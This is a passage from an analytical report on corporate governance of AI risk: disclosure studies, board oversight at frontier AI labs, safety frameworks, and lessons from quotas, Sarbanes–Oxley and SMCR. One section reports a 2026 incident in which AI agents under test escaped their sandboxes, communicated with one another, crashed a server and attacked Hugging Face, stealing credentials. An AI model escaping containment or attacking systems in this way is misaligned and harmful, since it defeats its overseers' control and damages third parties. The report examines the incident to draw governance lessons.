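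Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and found generic wording common in every group, though they did not measure how common. The largest technology companies tended to blame other people's misuse or faulty data and rarely acknowledged that their own systems might be at fault. Across all the filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. A company can easily list AI as a risk without having decided anything about how to use it.

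American law requires companies to disclose their most significant risks, and false or incomplete filings can lead to fines, lawsuits or criminal charges. The governance code, by contrast, is voluntary but supported by listing rules. Under both systems, companies' disclosures about AI have so far been frequent but mostly unspecific.

The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) attributes much of the rise among 350 large European companies to EU law. The AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, gave companies a new risk to report. EU law may explain the disclosures about regulation, but it does not fit the timing of the overall rise well. In the UK, the biggest jump was in reports published in 2024, and the Act came into force only in August of that year. The Conference Board also found similar growth in the United States, where it thought companies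 were responding more to the market than to regulation. The simplest explanation is that companies in all these places noticed generative AI at about the same time.

### Writing to persuade

Companies also use their reports to influence what readers think of them. Elsayed (2025), in *Strategic AI disclosures and legitimacy*, studied what 80 non-financial FTSE 100 companies wrote about AI between 2020 and 2023. The companies used both assertive passages, which promote their achievements, and defensive ones, which explain or justify something that might attract criticism. They moved from defensive to assertive writing after the Covid-19 pandemic.

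In a plain-language summary, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Company Legitimacy*, Elsayed explains that companies described during the pandemic how AI kept the business running and employees safe, and afterwards emphasised innovation and benefits to society. This suggests that changes in what companies write about AI may reflect changes in what they want to be known for. Elsayed acknowledges that the method involves subjective judgement and recommends interviewing managers about how they decide what to disclose. The study does not show that companies were misleading anyone, since favourable disclosures can be true.

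AI may soon make the text of reports harder to interpret. The FRC's *Corporate reporting remains human-led amid growing adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by Lancaster University which found that companies are starting to use generative AI, particularly to write the narrative parts of their reports. Adoption is still cautious and uneven. A specific, well-organised paragraph has been useful evidence about a company partly because someone had to collect the details. If software can make a thin policy sound specific, grading the text will reveal less about the company.

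### Looking beyond the annual report

Whether a company manages AI risk well depends on things an outsider rarely sees. It needs a list of its AI systems, tests of the important ones, people who can intervene, and a way to record and correct failures. The closest thing to a large survey of these practices is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies around the world. Its main findings were:

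- 40% reported that the board or a committee oversees AI
- 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems
- 72% reported no assessment of AI's impact of any kind
- 31% reported AI training for staff, but only 12% had structured training with comprehensive coverage

More than three times as many companies reported board oversight of AI as reported a policy on human oversight of AI systems. Such a policy is close to what King V, South Africa's governance code, recommends. Companies seem to be assigning responsibility to their boards before they set rules for the staff who work with AI, or at least reporting it sooner.

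In *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (2026), Katie Fowler, who directs the foundation's responsible business work, sees a large disconnect between companies' principles and how they carry them out. The data cannot fully support this, because the figures on practice also come from what companies disclose. Some of the 72% may assess their systems thoroughly but publish nothing about it. Some of the 12.4% may have a policy that staff ignore. The gap is better evidence of which practices companies think are worth publicising.

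The reports give a few details about the controls themselves. Santander reported an inventory of over 550 models that use machine learning, which is a basic control because a board cannot oversee systems that nobody has listed. But this is one bank's own statement, and it doesn't include how many of the models the bank has tested recently. Auditors at Siemens and GSK inspected what the companies did, but only the companies know the detailed results.

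Information on how companies handle AI incidents is even scarcer. Jaworski and Sutton recommend looking for it in regulators' enforcement records, court cases and databases of AI incidents. These sources have the opposite bias to annual reports because they mainly include failures serious or visible enough for an outsider to notice. A credit model that wrongly refuses people one at a time might not appear in any of them.

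None of these studies links board oversight of AI to results, such as fewer errors, complaints or incidents. Jaworski and Sutton's data could not be used for this because only four of the 9,821 annual reports described real harms. A study using public incident records would still need a very large sample. If 2% of companies have a serious, publicly known AI failure each year, and an effective board committee halves that risk, we would expect one failure a year among 100 companies with such a committee and two among 100 without. Chance could easily produce that difference. Companies with active committees might also find and disclose more of their failures, as US companies with new technology committees may have done with data breaches.

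Researchers could learn more from a smaller study with access to companies' internal records. They could ask a group of lenders for their lists of models and latest test results, and have someone independent repeat the tests. They could then check whether the lenders whose boards asked for those results had corrected more of the errors.

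## How far can board oversight be relied on at the companies that build frontier AI?

No governance code requires the main AI laboratories to account for how their boards work. Some of these boards have strong powers over safety on paper, and a committee at OpenAI has twice formally asked the company to delay models. But the public learns little about how directors use these powers, and at most laboratories outside shareholders cannot replace the directors. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within four days.

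### Who owns the laboratories and chooses their directors

The five best-known American-owned laboratories have different owners and legal forms:

| Laboratory | Legal form | Stock market | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Not listed | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders control the vote on the other three |
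| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet | Alphabet is on Nasdaq | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Nasdaq | Meta's shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | SpaceX has traded since June 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk runs the company |

Two of the five companies went public in 2026. ArcaMax describes xAI as part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which went public in mid-June, according to MSCI's *Private Company Insights* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June for a listing but had not settled on a date.

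None of these listings made a laboratory subject to a governance code, since the UK, South African and EU rules do not apply to American companies listed only in the United States. DeepMind is based in London, but Alphabet owns it and only Alphabet's shares are publicly traded.

American exchanges have compulsory board rules instead. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, and independent directors must oversee pay and nominations. A company counts as "controlled", however, if one person or group has more than half the votes for its directors, and it can then skip most of these rules. Anthropic qualifies because a trust elects most of its board. It uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

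If Anthropic were listed in London, its board would have to explain why it departs from the UK Corporate Governance Code. The code expects an independent chair, but Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The code also expects every director to stand for re-election each year, but Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms once most of the founders have left. In the US, Anthropic has to disclose these arrangements but does not have to justify them.

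OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This protects directors from investors who would sue them for putting safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't oblige them to put safety first. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance these interests, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not sue on those grounds.

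### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI's business dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes the dynamics behind the episode as still contested.

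One reading is that the board never had the power it seemed to have. It could legally dismiss the chief executive, but the company was worth little without its staff and its investor's computers, and the directors could not stop the staff from leaving. Staff also had money at stake, because a pending deal would let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86bn.

Another explanation is that OpenAI's board had real power and used it badly. It said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no examples, so employees had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to him. The statement was much like the "general" explanations that Arcot and colleagues found in British annual reports. A board that had prepared its case and a successor might have prevailed. Nobody can test this, but if it is true, better preparation could make such a power usable.

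It is also possible that the episode had little to do with safety. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, prompted Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety are hard to separate, because part-time directors can only oversee safety if they can believe what managers tell them.

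The British evidence is a further reason for caution, because the extra dismissals of chief executives that followed the Cadbury report came at companies with poor results. OpenAI was growing very fast in November 2023, and a board worried about a dangerous model would probably also face a popular chief executive and a thriving business.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation in which the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit, holds 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, and they extracted conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the foundation more power than its stake would suggest:

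- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require changes, up to halting the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

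These powers go well beyond anything in the UK or South African codes, which ask boards to oversee risk but don't say what a board may stop. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that it was unusual for a minority shareholder to have such oversight.

The foundation's independence is weaker than its legal position. For most of the following year, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. One condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is that the foundation must have a second director who sits only on its own board within a year. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, with a non-voting observer's seat at the company, which appears to meet this condition. The foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200bn, so halting a release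 could reduce the money it has to give away. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The committee has used its powers. In 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models, that its requests for more data had held up a release at other times, and that the company had not pushed back. This is better evidence than a paragraph in an annual report because it is testimony about particular decisions. But Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the reorganisation, points out that the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, or why. It is also unknown whether the company would have waited anyway.

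An incident in the summer of 2026 exposed a different limit of board oversight. OpenAI was testing models in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents running on these models found ways out and began communicating with one another in May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to one evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

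None of these models had reached the public, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. On paper the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and it could have required changes to the testing, but only if somebody told it about the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Ordinary boards faced the same difficulty with cyber risk, but at OpenAI the staff seem to have missed the significance of what they saw, so even a well-briefed committee might have learned too late.

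Managers have also slowed down without any visible push from the board. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then held back one called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal staff group advises on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The committee can step in afterwards. The delay is good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but it came two months after a public embarrassment, and it doesn't show what the board would do if managers wanted to go ahead.

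### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects directors through a special class of share that carries no right to profits. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it could elect one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's designers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the number would rise over time.

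Another special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. That percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares the company sells. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with those at other founder-controlled companies. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

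According to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic expected it to focus on long-range issues, such as whether leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further and credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions. The trust would presumably have to do so through its directors, who are not bound to vote as the trustees wish.

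The trust also lost its board majority in May 2026, when one of its directors resigned. The seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. During that time, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board even if all three had agreed. Under the company's rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties.

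A further check applies to one of the trust's four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, in which case employees vote on the decision. That seat decides who has the majority, because without it the trust and the founders have three directors each. Amodei's place on the nominating committee therefore matters more than it would at an ordinary company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

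This gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. It might prevent a similar crisis, since employees could vote instead of threatening to leave. It could also weaken the trust when its judgement matters most, because many employees presumably own shares and would lose money if a new director blocked a profitable model.

Critics had doubted Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let other shareholders override the trust, but the trust agreement was not public at the time. The founders' and employees' votes became public only with the listing.

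As far as is publicly known, the trust has used its power only to appoint directors, including Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trustees include a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert, a Harvard physicist and a global health leader. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He also saw no explicit rule giving the board the last word on releasing a dangerous model.

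### Safety frameworks as an informal code

Each of these laboratories publishes a safety framework, which states the severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five laboratories, promised to publish one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and to be open about how they carried out these commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information.

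When a laboratory publishes a framework for managing AI risk, the public can compare what it says it will do with what it does, much as under comply or explain. But each laboratory writes its own framework, chooses its own thresholds and can change both, whereas a company listed in London has to declare any departure from a code it can't rewrite.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets some expectations for oversight from outside the company. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to set out who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the organisation, including oversight by the board or one of its committees, and to give those people adequate resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with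 the EU's AI Act. This is close to "comply or explain", except that the company explains itself to a regulator rather than its shareholders.

Most attempts to measure the frameworks have graded documents. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that combined the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

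Like the Italian researchers' scoring of rules on related-party deals, this measures the quality of the stated procedures, and a laboratory could follow a weak framework faithfully. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government from 2023, using what each company had disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, though some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

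The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of independent experts uses public material and companies' survey answers to judge each company on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute wants tighter limits on AI, so it may grade harshly, and a single grade mixes policies with test results. The ranking is still informative. The two laboratories with unusual governance ranked highest, although their founders' interest in safety could explain both the governance and the grades.

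OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to review the document at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for the most dangerous class of model before any model reached that class, but it designated a model called Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without having added them. However, it paused some of its training and evaluation as Astra approached that level, and announced in August that it would revise the framework. The company kept to the framework's broad aim but missed specific commitments, as companies under governance codes often do.

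In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second, narrower document, written to meet the EU code and California's law. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker in several respects. The older framework provides for outside parties to evaluate models, while under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older one covers models that only staff use, while the new one mostly covers models released to others. California can penalize OpenAI for failing to follow the new document. That gives the company a reason to promise less, which may partly explain the difference.

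The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic has moved in a similar direction and that its scaling policy, the company's safety framework, no longer restrains it. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as a refusal to slow development alone, with most of Anthropic's proposals for pacing the frontier conditional on the rest of the industry. This may be reasonable, since a company that stops by itself could hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it makes any decision to pause depend on competitors that no single board oversees.

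### Who reads the explanation, and who is harmed

Researchers, journalists and campaigners read safety frameworks more closely than most fund managers read a governance report, and they notice small changes in wording, but they have no vote. Even shareholders have little power to respond. If every outside investor in Anthropic voted the same way on a general matter, they would have 49.9% of the vote. This is one reason the company is insulated from pressure for quick profits, but it is equally insulated from investors who think it is taking too much risk. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote everyone else.

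Other people have tried to hold a lab to its mission in court. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, sued to reverse its conversion to a for-profit business and to remove Altman. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its mission. State attorneys general are better placed because they can supervise charities. This gives them influence over OpenAI but not over Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, none of which answers to a charity. Customers can leave, but they are more likely to do so over price or quality than over a missed review date.

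A harder problem for board oversight is that an AI company's worst accidents would mostly hurt other people. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn its developer $5bn but carry a one in a thousand chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected harm would be $20bn, four times the gain, so the release would leave the world worse off in expectation. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852bn, their expected loss would be about $0.85bn, leaving them more than $4bn ahead, so directors who faithfully served them would release the model.

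OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, which addresses this problem directly. No governance code contains a similar rule. Anthropic's directors have to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders, so they can refuse such a bet but are not required to. Directors at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX owe the ordinary duty to the company and its shareholders. They can still turn down the release if they fear lawsuits or regulation, and the founders who control these companies may care about more than profit.

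A rule about what directors should consider is difficult to enforce, since nobody outside the boardroom can tell why they voted as they did. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the mission rule the most important of OpenAI's concessions. The group now wants the company to publish how it defines a safety decision, how often the committee has intervened, what resources the committee has, and what managers told it before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has promised to report publicly each year on its progress towards its mission and could include this information there, but the promise doesn't require it to.

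## Do binding rules and outside checks work better than codes?

Binding rules have worked faster than codes where the goal was easy to count, such as the number of women on boards. Outside checks on companies' controls also help, but they cost money and miss many problems. New AI laws combine features of both. The UK has dropped plans to strengthen its older rules on company reporting, and the United States has proposed weakening its own.

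### Women on boards: quotas and targets

Norway was the first country to set a quota for women on company boards. Women held 9% of board seats when Norway passed the law in 2003 (Ahern and Dittmar, 2012, *The Changing of the Boards*). The law set a target of about 40%, which companies had until 2005 to meet voluntarily. They fell short, so the government made the target compulsory. Companies met the quota after the government set a deadline of January 2008, with dissolution as the final penalty.

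France and Italy passed laws in 2011 setting quotas for women on company boards. France required 40% from 2017. Italy required 20% at first, then a third, and later 40%, and an Italian board that ignores the regulator's warnings eventually loses office. Women held about 7% of board seats at Italian listed companies in 2011 and more than 40% a decade later.

The UK set voluntary targets instead, published companies' figures and raised the target every five years. FTSE Women Leaders Review's *Achieving Gender Balance* (2026) gives the results for the FTSE 350:

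| Year | Women's share of board seats | Target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9.5% | 25% by 2015 |
| 2015 | 22% | 25% by 2015 |
| 2020 | 34% | 33% by 2020 |
| 2021 | 38% | 40% by 2025 |
| 2025 | 43% | 40% by 2025 |

British companies took eleven years to raise women's share of board seats from 9.5% to 40%, reaching that level in 2022. Norwegian companies, which were subject to a quota, made a similar increase in five. The UK still came close to the countries with quotas. IAS Plus' *FTSE Women Leaders review publishes 2024 update report* (2024) put its share at 42.1%, against 44.7% in France. The French figure covers only 40 companies, and the 100 largest British companies have since reached 44.4%.

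According to the Council of the EU, women made up on average about 40% of board members at the largest listed companies in EU countries with binding quotas in 2024, compared with 34% in countries with softer measures, such as recommendations in a governance code, and 17% in countries that had taken no action. Countries that pass quotas may already have cared more about equality, so the quotas may not explain the whole gap.

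### Did the threat of a law help?

The British targets were voluntary, but companies had good reason to think that a quota might follow if they did nothing. Lord Davies, whose review set the first target in 2011, advised the government to keep stronger measures in reserve in case companies did not respond. In 2012 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide law under which women would hold 40% of non-executive seats. The Cadbury Committee had similarly warned companies in 1992 that legislation might follow if they ignored its code.

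The fastest growth came in those years, which fits the idea that the threat worked. But women's share kept rising after Brexit, when an EU quota could no longer apply to British companies. Published rankings and pressure from investors probably mattered too. The UK listing rules now also include the 40% target on a "comply or explain" basis, according to Glass Lewis' *Gender Diversity on the Boards of the FTSE 350* (2026). In Norway, the threat alone did not get companies to 40%, so the government had to carry it out.

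### What the targets left alone

Companies mainly made the changes that counted towards the targets. Women hold 49.5% of non-executive seats in the FTSE 350 but only 15.4% of executive ones, and 8% of chief executives are women. According to the review, there are 1,172 female non-executives and 90 female executive directors. Even with no female executives, women would have held almost 40% of all board seats.

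Progress can also slip. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of FTSE 350 companies meeting the 40% target for women on boards fell from 73% to 69%, and the share with less than 33% women doubled to 12%. Some of this change reflects how much a single appointment can move the percentage on a small board. On a board of eight, replacing one of four women with a man cuts the share of women from 50% to 37.5%.

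Quotas have side effects. *Does mandatory gender balance work?* (Bøhren and Staubo, 2014) found that half the Norwegian companies exposed to the quota changed to a legal form that it did not cover. Ahern and Dittmar also found that the quota lowered companies' value because it brought in younger and less experienced directors. *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) disputed this, finding no reliable effect on value.

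### Sarbanes–Oxley: an auditor's opinion on controls

Internal controls are a closer parallel to AI risk management because outsiders cannot count them. The United States regulated these controls in Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on them.

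Smaller companies do not need the auditor's opinion. In 2010 Congress exempted companies with less than $75m of publicly held shares, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, also exempted companies with low revenue. These exemptions let researchers compare companies with and without the audit.

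GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Congress's watchdog, examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, in which companies corrected accounts they had already published. Among companies exempt from an audit of their controls, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of audited companies. The sample was small, and exempt companies are usually younger and smaller, so they might have had weaker controls even with an audit.

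SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show that the rate of serious restatements varied widely by type of company. Each year, 4.0% of newly listed companies with the exemption had one, compared with 1.5% of the largest audited companies. But the rate for small exempt companies was 2.5%, slightly lower than the 2.7% for mid-sized audited companies.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, found that exempt companies saved $388m in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies failed to report and fix weak controls, which the researchers linked to $719m of lower operating performance. They also estimated that unreported problems delayed a $935m fall in share values. The two losses shouldn't be added together, because a delayed fall mostly moves money from people who buy the shares in the meantime to people who sell them. The loss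 in operating performance alone was nearly twice the saving in audit fees.

McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, found no such harm from the 2020 exemption. Companies just under the revenue limit did not develop weaker controls or less reliable accounts than companies just over it. The exempt companies rarely paid for an audit voluntarily, which suggests they did not think it worth the price. The two studies cover different companies. Many of those exempted in 2020 were biotechnology firms with little revenue, and an audit may find less to correct in their simpler accounts.

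Auditors also miss many problems. In a 2023 study that GAO describes, auditors had warned about weak controls at only 34% of the companies that later corrected their accounts. They had given the other 66% a clean opinion, which they revised after the problem became public. An older study of 127 frauds found that auditors had reported serious weaknesses before 36 of them.

### What the audit costs

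When a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose that year by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The increase was smaller the year after. Companies also pay their own staff to document and test controls. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, this cost averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6m at those with ten or more.

The burden of Sarbanes-Oxley falls hardest on small companies, because much of the work is the same at any size. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1m. Abigail Allen of Brigham Young University told Congress that the auditor requirement hurt innovation (Thomson Reuters, *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*). Supporters can point out that costs fell as regulators learned. In 2007 the regulator for auditors replaced the first auditing standard, from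 2004, with one that cut unnecessary procedures. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers and found that costs had fallen over time, while people familiar with the act reported better financial reporting.

The UK's new declaration covers all material controls, including those over technology, but no outsider has to check it. The American rule requires an outside check but covers only financial reporting. Neither would be likely to catch the lender's drifting credit model. An American auditor would care about the model if it approved bad loans, because those affect the accounts. But if it refused sound applicants, there would be no loans to appear in the accounts.

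The American check may soon cover fewer companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed simplifying its categories of company. It estimates that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt from the auditor's opinion, including the many that already are, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. These companies account for only 6.5% of publicly held share value, so most investors' money would still be in companies that need the opinion.

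Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the SEC's proposal in its current form, notes that the exempt companies could also leave risk factors out of their periodic reports, where most American disclosure of AI risk appears. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) adds that even large companies going public would get temporary relief from the controls audit. OpenAI could get this relief if the SEC adopts the proposal before the company lists.

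### Putting a name to the responsibility

After the financial crisis, British politicians complained that nobody at the top of the failed banks had answered for what went wrong. Parliament passed a law in 2013 that led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for each important area of its business, and regulators must approve that manager. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

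The regime's best-known evaluation is favourable. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed firms in 2020, and about 95% reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) adds that the PRA found it easier to hold individuals to account. The FCA's 2019 review of banks, summarised in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, found that senior managers had become clear about what accountability meant for them.

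This evidence is weaker than it looks. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed 120 firms, fewer than a tenth of the 1,500 in the sector. These firms were also assessing a regime run by their own supervisor. The regime applied to all banks at once, so neither review could compare banks under it with similar banks outside it. Neither review measured whether banks made fewer serious mistakes.

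In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to see that TSB properly supervised its supplier. A bank that buys an AI model also has to settle who checks the supplier's work. The regime let the PRA hold an individual responsible without any rule about that particular technology, but the fine came five years after the failure.

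The UK government and both regulators now aim to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) made the first changes in April. It also repeats that the regime is widely thought to have made firms safer, but adds no measurement of this effect.

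### Where British reform stopped

Outside finance, no British regulator has comparable power over directors. The FRC can pursue some company directors but not others, as Sir John Kingman, who reviewed it in 2018, told a House of Commons committee. It can act against directors who are accountants, so if an accountant and an engineer on the same board approve the same misleading report, it can pursue only the accountant.

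The government had promised a bill to change this. According to Slaughter and May's *UK Corporate Governance reform* (2026), the bill would have replaced the FRC with a stronger regulator that could impose civil sanctions on directors for serious failures in their reporting duties, without going to court. It might also have put private companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover of £1bn under closer supervision, possibly including some large deployers of AI that no governance code covers.

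The minister responsible dropped the plan on 19 January 2026. In *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, McDougall (2026) gave three reasons: some of the reforms would raise costs for business, audits had improved since the collapse of Carillion, and parliamentary time was short. He promised to give the FRC a legal basis when time allowed, but by July nobody had set a date. Board Agenda's *FRC should be able to demand that firms share information* (2026) reports that Dame Jayne-Anne Gadhia, the government's choice to chair the regulator, told MPs that the FRC needed the power to demand information from companies under investigation. The FRC also depends on voluntary payments from the firms it regulates.

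Policy has since moved towards trusting directors more. In September 2026 the government began consulting on simpler company reports. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Modernising corporate reporting* argues that directors "should be trusted to decide what information is significant" for their business, and it links the reforms to a promise to cut administrative burdens by 25%. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, replied that the government should remove duplicate reporting but leave independent scrutiny alone, and it particularly opposed exempting medium-sized companies from audit (Umesh, 2026, *Corporate reporting reforms must protect business trust, ICAEW warns*). Its members earn fees from audits, but the American evidence gives its concern some support.

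If directors get more freedom to decide what is significant, companies whose reports are vague about AI will have even less reason to change.

### American states legislate for AI laboratories

Three American states have passed laws that reach the AI laboratories directly, whether or not they have a stock market listing:

| Law | In force | Main duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
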